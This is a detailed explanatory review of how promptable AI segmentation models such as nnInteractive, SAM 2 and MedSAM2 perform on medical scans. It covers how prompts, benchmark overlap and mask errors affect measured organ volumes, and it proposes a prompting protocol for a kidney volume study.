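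Task-specific models are also less accurate on small organs. In the same ESR session, Lappas and colleagues tested two of them, TotalSegmentator and MRSegmentator, on MRI scans of about 1,600 people. Both had average Dice scores above 0.90 for most of the major abdominal organs, but only about 0.63 for the gallbladder and pancreas.

Small or thin targets such as arteries tend to score lower than large ones such as kidneys, partly because the same edge error affects a larger share of their volume. If a model places the edge one voxel too far in all the way round, a ball 60 voxels across still has a Dice score of 0.95, but a ball 10 voxels across scores 0.68 and a long tube three voxels across scores 0.20.

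Before surgeons rebuild a breast with tissue from the abdomen, they have to find the small arteries that supply it, ideally ones at least 1.5 mm wide. *AI-based planning for DIEAP flap procedures* (Andrade, Loução and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 20 CT scans of these arteries. An algorithm estimated each artery's path and placed points along it on every slice to prompt the models. The mean Dice score was 0.15 for nnInteractive, 0.10 for SAM 2 and 0.08 for MedSAM2, with standard deviations between 0.07 and 0.10. The thinness of the vessels alone doesn't explain these low scores, because nnInteractive's surfaces were also an average of 17.6 mm from the true ones, many times the width of the vessel. The algorithm may have caused some of the error, since a wrong path would put the points in the wrong tissue.

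SAM seems to have particular trouble with branching structures, which researchers noticed soon after Meta released it. Across the 19 datasets tested in *Segment Anything Model for Medical Image Analysis* (2023), SAM did better on well-circumscribed objects and worse on targets such as brain tumours. *Generalist Vision Foundation Models for Medical Imaging* (Shi, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) reports that SAM's Dice scores on nine benchmarks were generally 0.1 to 0.4 below those of specialised models, and that it could not outline the blood vessels of the retina at all. SAM also failed on photographs of tree branches, so the difficulty was probably not mainly due to the images being medical. A click on a branch gives little indication of where the object ends. Fine-tuning on 20 retinal images at least tripled the Dice scores for the vessels.

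Low contrast matters because a model needs some visible change at the border. Without one, the mask tends to extend to the next strong edge, as it did in many of the radiotherapy scans. Disease makes this worse because it changes the organ's appearance, as cysts do, and because clinicians may have to judge where a diseased area ends without a visible line in the image. The pelvic tumours in the radiotherapy study came from four hospitals, and the two best combinations of model and prompt were both most accurate on those from Zurich, where the clinicians' outlines mostly followed visible borders. In Munich, the outlines often extended past them or included spiky projections. A model that traces visible borders will score lower against the Munich outlines even if it works equally well on both sets of scans.

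### Zero-shot, fine-tuned and task-specific models on the same scans

Dice scores from different studies are hard to compare because the scans, prompts and reference masks differ. The most useful comparisons come from running several kinds of model on the same scans.

| Target and scans | Promptable model, zero-shot | Promptable model, fine-tuned | Task-specific model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
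| Polycystic kidneys, 102 MRI scans | nnInteractive: 0.78 | Not tested | TotalSegmentator MRI: 0.32 | ESR, Cologne study |
| Prostate, 40 MRI scans | nnInteractive: 0.80 | Not tested | TotalSegmentator MRI: 0.85 | ESR, Cologne study |
| Bladder, rectum and prostate on MRI | MedSAM: 0.08 to 0.15 below nnU-Net | Smaller version of MedSAM: level with nnU-Net | nnU-Net: the yardstick | Buchner and colleagues |
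| Head and neck cancer | SAM, MedSAM, nnInteractive: less stable | Not tested | Specialised networks: more stable | *Is segmentation solved?* |
| Brain metastases, 73 MRI scans | SAM 3 with word and example box: 0.77 | SAM 3: 0.83 | Not tested | Xu and colleagues |
| Thin abdominal arteries, 9 CT scans | nnInteractive: 0.17 | nnInteractive: 0.27 | Not tested | Andrade and colleagues |

TotalSegmentator was the only task-specific model in the table that lost to a promptable one, and it lost on polycystic kidneys, a disease it was not designed for. On the pelvic scans, MedSAM trailed nnU-Net even on organs with clear borders, and it mostly scored below 0.6 on structures with separate left and right halves. Buchner and colleagues conclude from this comparison that general models are not yet reliable for clinical use. *The Cost of Consistency* reports a similar gap for SAM 3 and MedSAM3, which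 fell well short of nnU-Net on 3D scans. The paper also describes an attempt to close the gap by training on three perpendicular views at once, but the computation was too heavy to be practical.

Fine-tuning helped in every study in the table that tried it, but the results depended on the method. Xu and colleagues had only 85 training scans of brain metastases. When they froze SAM 3's original weights and trained small added modules, the Dice score rose from 0.77 to 0.83. Training all the weights gave 0.79, and training only the part that finds and outlines objects gave 0.76, slightly worse than no fine-tuning. Training all the weights probably gave a weaker result because a very large network can memorise a small training set.

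Andrade and colleagues fine-tuned nnInteractive to segment the thin arteries, using 20 scans for training and ten for testing. The masks became thinner and more continuous, like real vessels, and the researchers could measure the length of the arteries from them. But the mean Dice score was still very low, at 0.27. That mean leaves out one test patient for whom the fine-tuned model marked nothing. Counting the empty mask as 0 would lower the mean to 0.24.

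### How to read a benchmark

A benchmark is useful for predicting a model's accuracy in a new hospital only if the model did not train on the test scans, because a model can score well on its training scans by reproducing the masks it was fitted to. This overlap can easily happen by accident because most public medical datasets are popular for both training and testing. nnInteractive's developers trained it on more than 120 public datasets. Rokuss and colleagues trained LesionLocator partly on the Medical Segmentation Decathlon, a public collection of ten organ and tumour tasks. That collection also supplied four of the 13 datasets in the SAM 3 comparison and all the tasks in the October 2025 validation study by Esmaeili and colleagues.

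Esmaeili and colleagues acknowledge that they did not rule out overlap between training and test data, and say that most work on foundation models has the same limitation. The LesionLocator paper omits some results for a competing model, NVIDIA's VISTA, partly because VISTA had trained on the test data. The risk is smaller for SAM 2, which Meta trained on general images and video. For nnInteractive and MedSAM2, results on private hospital scans are stronger evidence than results on public ones. This strengthens the Cologne study and the radiotherapy study, which took most of its tumours from hospital records. A group can avoid the problem by testing a model on its own unpublished scans.

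Prompts taken from the reference mask also make results look better, because a real user has no such mask to copy. In the radiotherapy study, the best-performing prompt was the expert's outline on three slices through the middle of the tumour. For a round tumour 30 mm across, at the study's most common voxel size of 1.5 mm, those outlines contain about a fifth of the tumour's voxels. Real users' prompts can still give good results. In *Abstract Book PART II* (2026), from the European radiotherapy society ESTRO, radiation oncologists who prompted nnInteractive themselves reached a mean Dice score of 0.86 on 25 tumours, mostly with scribbles and lassos.

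An average score can hide the scans that matter most. If 90 of 100 scans score 0.95 and ten score 0.40, the mean is about 0.90, the same as if every scan had scored 0.90, but one patient in ten has a badly wrong kidney volume. The median is 0.95, which hides these failures completely. The standard deviation helps show them, and the worst score or the share of scans below some limit helps more. The average also depends on how a paper counted empty masks, since leaving them out raises it.

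Results can also depend on whether the test prompted the model in the way its developers did during training. Esmaeili and colleagues tested SAM 2, SAM-Med3D, SAM-Med2D (a version of SAM for 2D medical images) and SegVol (a 3D model for CT) on the hippocampus, brain tumours, the pancreas, the prostate and lung tumours. A program placed clicks at random in regions that the current mask had got wrong, for 100 rounds of corrections. SegVol improved at first and then got worse as the clicks accumulated, possibly because closely packed points made it mark too little. SAM-Med3D discarded clicks marking the background, so it could not trim a mask that had spread too far. Both results partly reflect how well the models handled an unfamiliar way of clicking.

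The ranking of the models also changed with the number of clicks. On the thick-sliced prostate scans, the 3D models were more accurate at first, but SAM 2 and SAM-Med2D passed them after about 30 rounds. On the pancreas, SegVol stayed ahead throughout. For each task, Esmaeili and colleagues set a threshold at the Dice score that nnU-Net exceeded on three-quarters of its scans, then counted the rounds needed to reach it. On the hippocampus, only SAM 2 reached the threshold. They also recommend scoring the whole scan at its original resolution, because some evaluations score only a crop around the target, so the model doesn't have to locate it.

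A hospital group whose staff will place two or three scribbles on each kidney would learn little from a model's accuracy score after 100 random clicks. The score after the first few prompts is more relevant, preferably from a test that used scribbles.

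## Prompting the model and what the prompt does to the volume

With a promptable model, the measuring instrument consists of the model, the prompt, and whoever places the prompt. A study that reports its model but not its prompting method has therefore described only part of its instrument.

### What a reference prompt gives away

Most published accuracy figures come from reference prompts. A tight reference box gives the model the exact width and height of the structure on that slice, which is why SAM 3's scores on lesions overstate its accuracy. A three-dimensional box also gives the depth. The ellipsoid method needs only these three lengths, so the box alone would give a rough kidney volume.

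Users will draw the box slightly off. If a kidney measures 80 by 60 mm on one slice and the user leaves a margin of 1.5 mm, or one pixel, on every side, the box has 9% more area than the reference box. A good model's segmentation usually changes little with a small margin, but larger margins can make it less accurate. *Depthwise-Dilated Convolutional Adapters for Medical Object Tracking and Segmentation* (2025) tested a version of MedSAM2 with randomly enlarged reference boxes. Up to five to seven extra pixels per side made little difference. With up to 19, the Dice score fell from 0.92 to 0.83 and the average distance between the predicted and reference surfaces more than tripled.

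### Twenty students prompting the same bones

Magg, ter Wee and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting with the human-touch*, compared reference prompts with human ones. The Amsterdam group selected 404 slices from 49 CT scans of the wrist, lower leg, shoulder and hip, with bones and metal implants as the segmentation targets. They ran 11 promptable models with reference prompts, then chose the most accurate, with a preference for small models, to test with human prompts.

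Twenty medical students drew a tight box around each bone and, in a separate pass, clicked its centre, defined as the pixel farthest from the edge. The program that computed the reference prompts used the same definitions. The students practised on up to 34 slices, and the researchers gave feedback until each student followed the rules consistently. Each student then prompted 600 slices, of which 230 were unannounced repeats. A click took about 4 seconds and a box about 11.

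The table gives the median agreement between prompts for the same bone on the same slice.

| | Same student, twice | Two students | Student and reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of boxes (IoU) | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Distance between centre points | 1.0 mm | 1.4 mm | 1.5 mm |

Repeated prompts by the same student agreed better than prompts by different students. Accuracy also varied widely between students. After the same training, one student's boxes had a median IoU of 0.79 with the reference boxes, and another's had 0.93. The students tended to draw boxes slightly too large, by a median of 0.8 mm in width and 1.0 mm in height. Prompts were most consistent for wrist bones, which look round on a slice, and least consistent for the pelvis, the tibia and the implants.

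Human prompts lowered the Dice score by an average of 2.07 points (on a scale of 0 to 100) for 2D models and 1.06 points for 3D models. The loss depended on the type of prompt:

| Prompt | Average loss, 2D models | Average loss, 3D models |
|---|---|---|
| Box | 2.7 points | 1.8 points |
| Centre point | 1.3 points | 0.8 points |
| Box and point | 2.6 points | 0.6 points |

Scores fell more for boxes than for points when students drew the prompts, which fits the idea that a box taken from the reference mask reveals more about that mask. Student-drawn boxes still gave better masks than student-drawn points. The best 2D score, from the smallest version of SAM 2.1 with a box and a point, fell from 0.92 to 0.90, and the best 3D score, from MedSAM2 with a box, fell from 0.80 to 0.77. The 2D and 3D scores are not comparable because the researchers scored 2D models only on the prompted slices and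 3D models on the whole bone.

A loss of one or two points is small, but ordinary users would probably lose more. These students worked from written rules that matched the reference prompts, and the researchers had already chosen the slices, leaving out the top and bottom 10% of each bone. Bones also have sharper edges on CT than a kidney has where it touches the liver on MRI. But the students could not correct the masks, and corrections might recover some of the loss. The study reports overlap and surface distances, not volumes, so the effect on a volume could be larger or smaller than these figures suggest.

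Two changes to the prompting made far more difference than the switch from reference to human prompts, although the researchers tested both only with reference prompts. The first was to mark where the bone ends, which takes two extra marks per structure. SAM 2.1 and MedSAM2 tend to continue the outline past the top and bottom of a structure. When Magg and colleagues stopped the propagation at the true end slices, the Dice score for box prompts rose from 0.80 to 0.84 for MedSAM2 and from 0.66 to 0.83 for one version of SAM 2.1. The second change was to prompt on several slices. With boxes on all the selected slices instead of one, nnInteractive's Dice score rose from 0.76 to 0.90, higher than MedSAM2's. Most versions of SAM 2.1 got worse with several starting slices.

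Magg and colleagues also tested whether larger differences between two prompts went with larger differences between the two masks. This was true for nearly every combination of model and prompt, even when the same student had placed both prompts. The exceptions were nnInteractive with a box and a point, and the smallest SAM 2.1 in 3D with a point. The researchers then repeated the test between students, starting with the student whose prompts were closest to everyone else's. The association appeared for SAM 2.1 with this first student, and for nnInteractive when the test reached the student who ranked sixth.

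A mask can pass this test and still be unstable, because passing only means that the size of the change in the prompt did not predict the size of the change in the mask. With the SAM 2.1 combination, the average Dice score between two masks from the same student was only 0.80. In one wrist scan, two almost identical clicks gave masks with a score of 0.73, while nnInteractive's masks for a similar pair of clicks scored 0.99. On average, nnInteractive's repeat masks with a box and a point scored 0.88. Two masks with that score can have the same volume, or one can be up to 27% larger than the other.

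### When the prompt is itself a mask

Some models accept a rough mask as a prompt, which can come from another model, from an earlier scan or from the model's own previous attempt. Chattopadhyay, Demir and Niethammer (2026), in *On the Robustness of Foundational 3D Medical Image Segmentation Models*, tested what happens when that mask is wrong. The San Diego group took expert masks of 13 abdominal structures in 30 CT scans and damaged them in four ways:

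- enlarging them by 1 to 8 voxels in every direction
- shrinking them by 1 to 8 voxels
- hollowing them out, leaving a shell 1 to 8 voxels thick
- shifting them by up to 3 voxels along each axis

They then gave the damaged masks to nnInteractive and SAM-Med3D.

Both models did worse as the damage to the mask prompts increased, and they did worse with shrunken masks than with enlarged ones. nnInteractive tended to mark too much when the prompt was too large and too little when it was too small. It did much better with hollow masks, filling in the cavity. A hollow mask can lack as many voxels as a shrunken one, so showing the model where the edge is seems to matter most. This agrees with the radiotherapy study by Blöcker and colleagues, in which outlines worked better than boxes or points.

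Accuracy also depended on the organ's size and shape, and small shifts had little effect on it for large, regular organs. The liver's Dice score barely dropped until the errors exceeded about five voxels, while the scores for the kidneys, spleen and gallbladder fell sooner. The pancreas and aorta also lost accuracy quickly.

With accurate prompts, nnInteractive clearly outperformed SAM-Med3D, but it lost accuracy faster as the prompts got worse. One likely reason is that nnInteractive receives the prompt at full resolution, so it can closely follow the prompt's edge, even when that edge is wrong. SAM-Med3D also had an advantage because the researchers cropped each scan around the correct organ before running the model.

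Using last year's kidney mask as the prompt for this year's scan can bias a study that measures growth. If the kidney has grown, last year's mask is slightly too small, and a model that follows its prompt will underestimate the growth. The size of this effect is unknown, because at 5% growth a year the edge of a kidney moves by only about half a millimetre, whereas the smallest error in the San Diego experiment was one voxel. A fresh prompt on each scan avoids the bias.

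### Ambiguity between users and instability in the model

Volumes can differ between prompts for two reasons. Users may disagree about what to outline, or a model may react strongly to tiny differences between prompts that mean the same thing. Germani, Nyangoh-Timoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Prompt Dependence to Evaluate Segmentation Reliability in Gynecological MRI*, separated the two with a standard result about variances:

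total variance ≈ E_B[Var_Δ(S(I, B + Δ))] + Var_B(S(I, B))

Here S(I, B) is the mask the model produces for image I and box B, and Δ is a small error in drawing the box. The first term, which the researchers call local sensitivity, is the variation caused by such errors, averaged over all the boxes a competent user might draw. The second, which they call prompt ambiguity, is the variation between those boxes.

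Germani and colleagues estimated ambiguity by training a small network to predict the range of plausible boxes from the image. They estimated sensitivity by moving and resizing the box until the mask changed by more than a set tolerance. The smallest such change to the box is the stability margin, and a larger margin means a steadier mask. They tested MedSAM and MobileSAM, a small version of SAM, on MRI scans of the uterus in 81 patients and of the bladder in 94.

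Ambiguity and sensitivity were almost uncorrelated (correlations between −0.07 and 0.05), so they seem to reflect different problems. More ambiguous images had lower Dice scores in all four combinations of model and organ, with correlations between −0.30 and −0.45. On the bladder scans, MobileSAM scored 0.73 on slices with low ambiguity and low sensitivity, but 0.29 on slices where both were high.

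The stability margin tracked accuracy less consistently. Steadier masks were more accurate in three of the four combinations but less accurate for MedSAM on the uterus, where the correlation was −0.46. That figure may be unreliable, because the estimated margins there were far smaller than any change the researchers had tested. The ambiguity measure is also limited because each slice had one reference box rather than boxes from several users. The network therefore learned how boxes vary across similar images, which is only a stand-in for how people disagree about one image.

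Distinguishing ambiguity from instability is still useful because the remedies differ. Written rules about what counts as kidney reduce ambiguity, but they cannot stop a model's output from changing sharply when a box moves by one pixel. Averaging predictions can make the output more stable. In *SAIF*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran each SAM-type model on many slightly moved and resized copies of the same box, kept the most stable results and averaged their probabilities. This raised MedSAM's Dice score from 0.61 to 0.66 on abdominal CT slices and by 0.04 to 0.08 on three sets of bowel polyp images, with no further training.

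Wu and colleagues also had the software set a new cut-off for each image. A volume study should not copy this, because a change of cut-off can look like growth. The kidney group could instead average the probabilities from, say, ten slightly varied boxes and apply the same cut-off to every scan.

### Where the prompts come from

*Prompt Engineering in the Segment Anything Model* (Jiang, Li and Cheng, 2025) reviews ways of prompting SAM and its descendants up to the end of 2025. It describes points as quick but sensitive to placement, boxes as strong constraints that work well with automatic detectors, and masks as the most informative prompts but the ones that take the most work to obtain. It also cites a benchmark in which human prompts outperformed six automatic strategies by 29% in complex domains.

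People can decide what belongs to the organ and notice when a mask is wrong, but their prompts vary. Some studies remove most of this variation with a minimal fixed prompt. *Multicenter Validation of Foundation Model Adaptation for Automated Pancreatic Tumor Delineation* (2026) gave nnInteractive one point inside each tumour and MedSAM2 a box on the central slice, with no corrections. This rule is easy to repeat, but it omits the corrections that nnInteractive was designed for.

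A detector always gives the same prompt for the same scan. *Enhancing MedSAM with a Lightweight Box Predictor for Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) presents a partly automated method in which the user clicks once and a small network turns the click into a box for MedSAM. The Dice score was 0.003 to 0.015 higher than with the click alone on four datasets.

The same results show that a prompt can improve the Dice score while making the volume less accurate. Recall is the share of the reference mask that the model marked, and precision is the share of the model's mask that lies inside the reference. Recall divided by precision is therefore the size of the model's mask relative to the reference. On brain tumours, the average recall and precision imply masks about 1% too small with the click and about 4% too large with the predicted box. On breast ultrasound, they imply masks about 1% too large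 with the click and 4% too large with the box. Combining the click with the box brought both datasets' masks within about 1.5% of the reference size, with almost the same Dice score as the box alone. These figures are rough because they come from averages over many images.

An earlier mask can also be the prompt. *Automated workflow for target volume propagation* (2026) describes aligning the original outline of a lung tumour with each new treatment scan and then using it to prompt MedSAM2 or nnInteractive. This suits radiotherapy, where the software has to find the same tumour on each new scan. It's less suitable for detecting small changes in size, for the reason given above.

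The newest source of prompts is a general-purpose AI agent. In *nnInteractive Agent* (October 2026), Isensee and colleagues connected Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to nnInteractive. The agent receives a request in plain language, finds the structure in rendered slices, places prompts, checks the mask in 3D and corrects it. The researchers gave the agents 19 software tools and written advice from experienced users, but did not train them for this task.

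The benchmark had 51 targets in 14 images, including CT, MRI and PET scans of people and detailed CT scans of a mouse and an ant.

| Source of the prompts | Mean Dice score |
|---|---|
| Codex, given the location of each target | 0.86 |
| Claude Code, given the location of each target | 0.85 |
| Codex, given only the names | 0.84 |
| Claude Code, given only the names | 0.81 |
| One point inside each target, no agent | 0.71 |
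| VoxTell, given only the names | 0.54 |

The agents used two to three prompts per target, nearly all scribbles. When given the locations, they did about as well as a program that used the reference masks to place the same number of scribbles. A single point was enough for some structures but failed on others. On one liver it gave a Dice score of 0.00, while the agents scored 0.95 to 0.96. The agents did badly on thin structures such as the optic nerve. They also stopped prompting too early, whereas the program kept improving with more prompts.

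VoxTell's average doesn't show how uneven its results were. It beat both agents on seven of the nine ordinary scans of people, but failed on leg muscles, foot bones and the animals. It also returned an empty mask for "the tumor of the right adrenal gland" but scored 0.79 with "adrenal tumor". Text prompts need to be chosen as carefully as boxes, and a study should fix their exact wording in advance.

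An agent could prompt all 600 scans in the invented kidney study. At the benchmark's rate of about four minutes and, with Claude Code, $1.29 to $1.46 per image, that would take about 40 hours and cost less than $900. Masks scored about 0.70 when the agent noted doubts about them and 0.92 otherwise. But the benchmark is small, and Isensee and colleagues did not compare the agents with human annotators. The average score changed little over three runs, but individual masks could still have changed. An agent also decides for itself what belongs to an organ unless someone tells it, and a commercial agent sends images of the scan to its provider, which a hospital may not allow.

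Trained people are still the safer main source of prompts for the kidney study, because nobody has yet shown how much kidney volumes vary from run to run when an agent does the prompting. An agent could prompt the practice scans alongside them, which would let the group measure that variation with little extra effort.

### A prompting protocol

The group should write its prompting rules before anyone opens a study scan. The rules below suit nnInteractive, and their numbers are reasonable starting points that the group should adjust on practice scans.

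1. Define the kidney in words and pictures: cysts count, and the fat and vessels at the centre do not.
2. Mark the first and last slice that contain each kidney. The software then opens three slices, a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way along, and the reader draws a tight box around the kidney on each. Readers do not choose the slices themselves.
3. Allow up to five corrections per kidney, each a single scribble. Correct the largest error first, check the whole kidney again after each scribble, and undo any scribble that makes the mask worse.
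4. Stop when no slice has a missing or extra area more than two pixels wide, and nothing is marked beyond the end slices. Look for missing parts first. The advice that Isensee and colleagues wrote for their agents warns that "a result that looks clean is often too small".
5. If the mask still fails after five corrections, a specialist outlines the kidney by hand and the patient stays in the study.
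6. Train every reader on scans from outside the study, with feedback, until their prompts follow the rules. Include hidden repeats in the practice set and later in the study itself.
7. Hide the volume, the patient's other scan and any treatment information while the reader works.
8. Save the position, type and order of every prompt, along with the reader's name, the model version, the cut-off, and the mask after each step.

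The fifth rule prevents researchers from excluding cases that need heavy correction, a common shortcut. In *Development and validation of an interpretable ensemble model* (2026), a study of breast cancer on MRI, radiologists drew boxes to prompt a version of MedSAM, which cut the average time per case from 15.3 minutes to 2.8. But the researchers excluded cases that needed more than 20% manual correction. These patients probably had the most irregular tumours, so the results come from an easier group than the one the hospital treats. In a kidney study, the same exclusion could remove the most severely affected patients.

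The record in the eighth rule lets anyone reproduce a volume by replaying the saved prompts, because these models normally give the same mask for the same image and prompt. The group can also replay them through a newer model to see how much the volumes change, without asking the readers to start again.

### What three readers would do to one volume

In a hypothetical example, three readers prompt the model on the same MRI scan and get total kidney volumes of 1,480, 1,530 and 1,590 mL. The mean is 1,533 mL and the standard deviation is 55 mL, or about 3.6% of the mean.

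The standard deviation between readers is about 3.6% of the volume. If one reader measured a patient's first scan and another the second, the change of reader alone would give the difference between the two volumes a standard deviation of about 3.6% × √2 = 5.1%. That is close to a year's growth in polycystic kidney disease, which averages about 5%. The same reader should therefore prompt both scans, so that any consistent habit cancels out. Averaging three readers' volumes would lower the spread to about 2.1%, but would take three times the work.

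The spread can also change a treatment decision. For a 41-year-old patient who is 1.70 m tall, the first two volumes fall in Mayo class 1C and the third falls in class 1D.

Three readings of one scan give only a rough estimate of the spread. If readers' volumes follow a normal distribution, the true spread could plausibly be from 1.9% to 23%. Reading more scans would show whether the same reader always measures the largest volume, and adding readers would give a more precise estimate of how much readers in general differ.

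Repeat readings show what to fix. Suppose the same three readers prompt the scan again a week later and get 1,470, 1,540 and 1,580 mL. Each reader's volume has changed by 10 mL, which gives a spread within readers of about 7 mL, or 0.5%. Nearly all the disagreement is between readers. They probably have different ideas about the edge or the centre of the kidney, so the group should define these more clearly and retrain them. If each reader's volume had instead changed by 80 mL, clearer definitions would help much less, and the group should try prompting on more slices, averaging over varied boxes or using another model.

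## Errors in the mask and which way they move the volume

Careful prompting makes a volume measurement more repeatable, but the measurement can still be wrong in the same way every time. The Dice score is of little help in detecting this error because it does not show whether a mask is too large or too small.

### What one millimetre does to a volume

Many errors amount to an edge that lies slightly too far out or too far in. The effect is easiest to work out for a sphere of radius r. If the mask's surface lies a distance d outside the true surface, the volume is too large by a factor of

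k = ((r + d) / r)³

If a mask's boundary lies the same distance outside a sphere's true surface everywhere, the mask contains the whole sphere and the Dice score is 2 / (1 + k), where k is the mask's volume divided by the sphere's. For an outward shift of 1 mm, k is 1.2³, or 1.73, when the sphere's radius is 5 mm, and 1.02³, or 1.06, when it is 50 mm.

| Radius | True volume | Edge 1 mm too far out | Dice score | Edge 1 mm too far in | Dice score |
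|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 0.5 mL | +73% | 0.73 | −49% | 0.68 |
| 10 mm | 4.2 mL | +33% | 0.86 | −27% | 0.84 |
| 20 mm | 34 mL | +16% | 0.93 | −14% | 0.92 |
| 50 mm | 524 mL | +6% | 0.97 | −6% | 0.97 |

If the mask boundary shifts by a small distance d, the relative error in volume is roughly d times the surface area divided by the volume, which is 3d/r for a sphere of radius r. Long or lumpy shapes have more surface area than a sphere of the same volume, so the same shift causes a larger relative error.

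The largest sphere in the table has about the same volume as one kidney in the invented 46-year-old patient. Moving its boundary outward by 1 mm, or two-thirds of a pixel in that study, adds more volume than an average year's growth, and hardly anyone would notice the change on screen.

### The common failures

| Failure | Usual direction of the volume error | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage into tissue of similar brightness | Too high | A bulge across the organ's border; a jump in marked area from one slice to the next |
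| Propagation past the end of the organ | Too high | Marked voxels above the top slice or below the bottom one |
| Propagation that fades far from the prompt | Too low | The ends of a long organ have no mask |
| Missed small lesions or separate parts | Too low | Fewer separate pieces than a radiologist counts |
| Dropped cysts or dead tissue | Too low | Holes in the mask, or bites out of its edge |
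| Filled areas that the protocol leaves out | Too high | A solid mask where the protocol requires a gap |
| Thick slices | Either, depending on the treatment of mixed voxels | A stepped edge when viewed from the front or side |
| Coarse resampling | Often too low for small or thin targets | Rounded corners; a different volume after conversion back to the original voxels |
| A lower cut-off | Too high | Usually nothing visible |
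| New scanner, contrast phase or MRI sequence | Hard to predict | A step in the volumes at the date of the change |

### Leakage into similar tissue

Where the target touches tissue of similar brightness, the mask tends to leak across to the next strong edge. Both kidneys are at risk of this, since the right one lies against the liver and the left one against the spleen. *Learning Generalizable 3D Medical Image Representations from Mask-Guided Self-Supervision* (2026) reports that propagation in SAM 2 can also merge adjacent structures.

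Leaks from large organs often change the volume less than their appearance suggests. A leak 3 cm wide, 3 cm high and 1 cm deep would stand out on screen, but it would add only 9 mL, or 0.8%, to the invented patient's kidney volume of 1,062 mL. Moving the boundary outward by 1 mm all round both kidneys would add about seven times as much. In a 10 mL tumour, a 9 mL leak would nearly double the measured volume.

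A scribble that marks the leak as background can remove it, but the user then has to recheck the rest of the mask. The kidney group could also outline the liver and spleen with a task-specific model and subtract any overlap from the kidney mask, provided someone checks that those outlines contain no kidney.

### Past the end of the organ, or short of it

Models that segment a scan slice by slice can continue past the end of the organ. Chen, Yildiz and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Volumetric Medical Image Annotation via Short-Long Memory SAM 2*, fine-tuned SAM 2 on five scans for each of eight tasks, then gave it an expert's mask of the central slice of each new scan. On MRI scans of the kidneys, its segmentation sometimes continued into the spleen. In one example, it stopped only where the spleen met the much darker lung.

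On CT scans of the thigh bone, the mask could continue into the hip bone. The mean Dice score was 0.63, which is consistent with a mask up to 2.2 times the right size. A modified version of the model scored 0.96. The two versions did about equally well on slices that contained the thigh bone, so most of the difference came from slices beyond the end of the bone.

Chen and colleagues attribute the problem to SAM 2's memory. It keeps the prompted slice throughout, even when the organ no longer looks like that slice, and the combined influence of several recent slices biases the model towards continuing the segmentation. The modified version adds a second memory that holds only the latest slice. This raised the average Dice score over the eight tasks from 0.69 to 0.83, although both versions scored 0.96 for the spleen on CT.

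Another remedy is a stopping rule. *MedicoSAM* (2025) describes software that can stop propagating the mask when the overlap between masks on neighbouring slices meets a set criterion. This criterion needs care because a real organ also shrinks quickly at its ends. On an ellipsoid kidney that spans 43 slices, the IoU of neighbouring outlines falls below 0.8 four slices from each end, and stopping there would lose about 5% of the volume. The rule would also fail to stop a mask that passes smoothly from kidney to spleen. Having a person mark the end slices, as in the prompting protocol above, avoids both problems.

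The opposite error occurs when the propagated mask disappears before it reaches the end of the organ. *Inference-Time Orthogonal Seeding Enables Geometry-Aligned 3D Organ Segmentation for Slice-Propagation Methods* (Haque, Kataria and Elhabian, 2026) examines methods that carry one outlined slice through a CT scan by matching each slice to the next. These methods are simpler than SAM 2, which the study did not include. In one example, the mask was accurate near the outlined slice but missed the head and tail of the pancreas.

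Adding outlines helped only when they lay in different planes. Over 342 scans of the liver, pancreas and spleen, one such method had a mean Dice score of 0.60 with one horizontal outline, 0.54 with three parallel outlines and 0.73 with three perpendicular ones. Perpendicular outlines leave fewer voxels far from any prompt, and the software gave each outline more weight near its own slice. Haque and colleagues expect less benefit for thin or branching structures. They used the reference masks to choose the slices, so real users might also gain less.

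*Towards Affordable Tumor Segmentation and Visualization for 3D Breast MRI Using SAM2* (2025) reports that propagation from a single prompt was more stable when it began at the tumour's central slice.

### Missed lesions and separate parts

A small lesion may occupy only a few voxels, and a model biased towards a single connected object may leave out a detached piece. Suppose a patient has one tumour with a radius of 20 mm and four with a radius of 5 mm. A model that misses all four small ones underestimates the total volume by only 6% and still has a Dice score of 0.97. But its mask shows one tumour instead of five, and oncologists often treat a new tumour as a sign of progression whatever its size.

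In Andrade and colleagues' study of thin abdominal arteries, fine-tuning nnInteractive reduced an error that raised the volume but introduced another that lowered it. In some patients, the original model produced blobs that included a lot of surrounding tissue. The fine-tuned model marked nothing in one patient, whose vessels appeared as a row of disconnected bright islands, because fine-tuning had biased it toward continuous tubes. The original model did mark those islands.

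Clean-up software can also delete real tissue from a mask. A common step keeps only the largest connected piece, so if both kidneys are in one mask, it removes one of them and roughly halves the total volume. The remedy is to prompt each kidney or lesion separately, compare the number of pieces with a radiologist's count, and save the mask from before any clean-up.

### Cysts and dead tissue

A model trained mainly on healthy kidneys may leave out large cysts, which lowers the measured kidney volume. TotalSegmentator probably did this on polycystic kidneys. Many people with polycystic kidney disease also have liver cysts, and a model that relies on the brightness of fluid on MRI may include some of these, which raises the measured volume.

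A cyst missing from the mask is an error only if the kidney is defined to include cysts. Koukoutegos and colleagues counted cysts as part of the kidney. Physician's Weekly describes an automated method, developed on MRI scans from 210 patients, that by design excludes cysts bulging from the kidney's surface. The two methods would give different volumes for a patient with such cysts even if both worked perfectly, so a study should not combine their measurements.

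Dead tissue in the middle of a tumour causes a similar problem. It takes up little contrast dye, so the tumour can look like a bright ring around a dark core. For a tumour with a radius of 15 mm and a living rim 5 mm thick, a mask of the rim alone would miss the core, which is 30% of the volume. If the study measures only living tissue, filling the core would make the volume 42% too large.

The protocol should therefore state whether each of these regions counts toward the volume, and show examples. Users of a promptable model can then include or exclude the cyst or core by scribbling inside it. The training masks for a task-specific model need to follow the same definition.

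### Thick slices and mixed voxels

With thicker slices, a larger share of voxels contain two tissues. In the invented study, a voxel measures 1.5 × 1.5 × 4 mm. For a kidney-sized sphere with a radius of 50 mm, the voxels that the surface cuts through add up to about 21% of the organ's volume, and on average half of each lies inside. A model would overestimate the volume by about 10% if it included every mixed voxel and underestimate it by about the same amount if it excluded them all. With 1 mm voxels, the error would be about 4.5% in either direction.

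Leaving out an end slice loses a much larger share of the volume when the target is small. The loss is about 0.2% for a kidney that spans 43 slices, but about 26% for a round lesion 12 mm across, which spans only three slices of the same thickness.

Thick slices also make the reference mask less reliable. In a post on the 3D Slicer software forum, *TotalSegmentator for MRI dataset*, a person who is apparently one of the model's developers writes that good reference masks are hard to draw on such scans. The developers still kept many low-resolution scans in the training set because they wanted a model that worked on any MRI sequence, even if it was somewhat less accurate on sharp scans.

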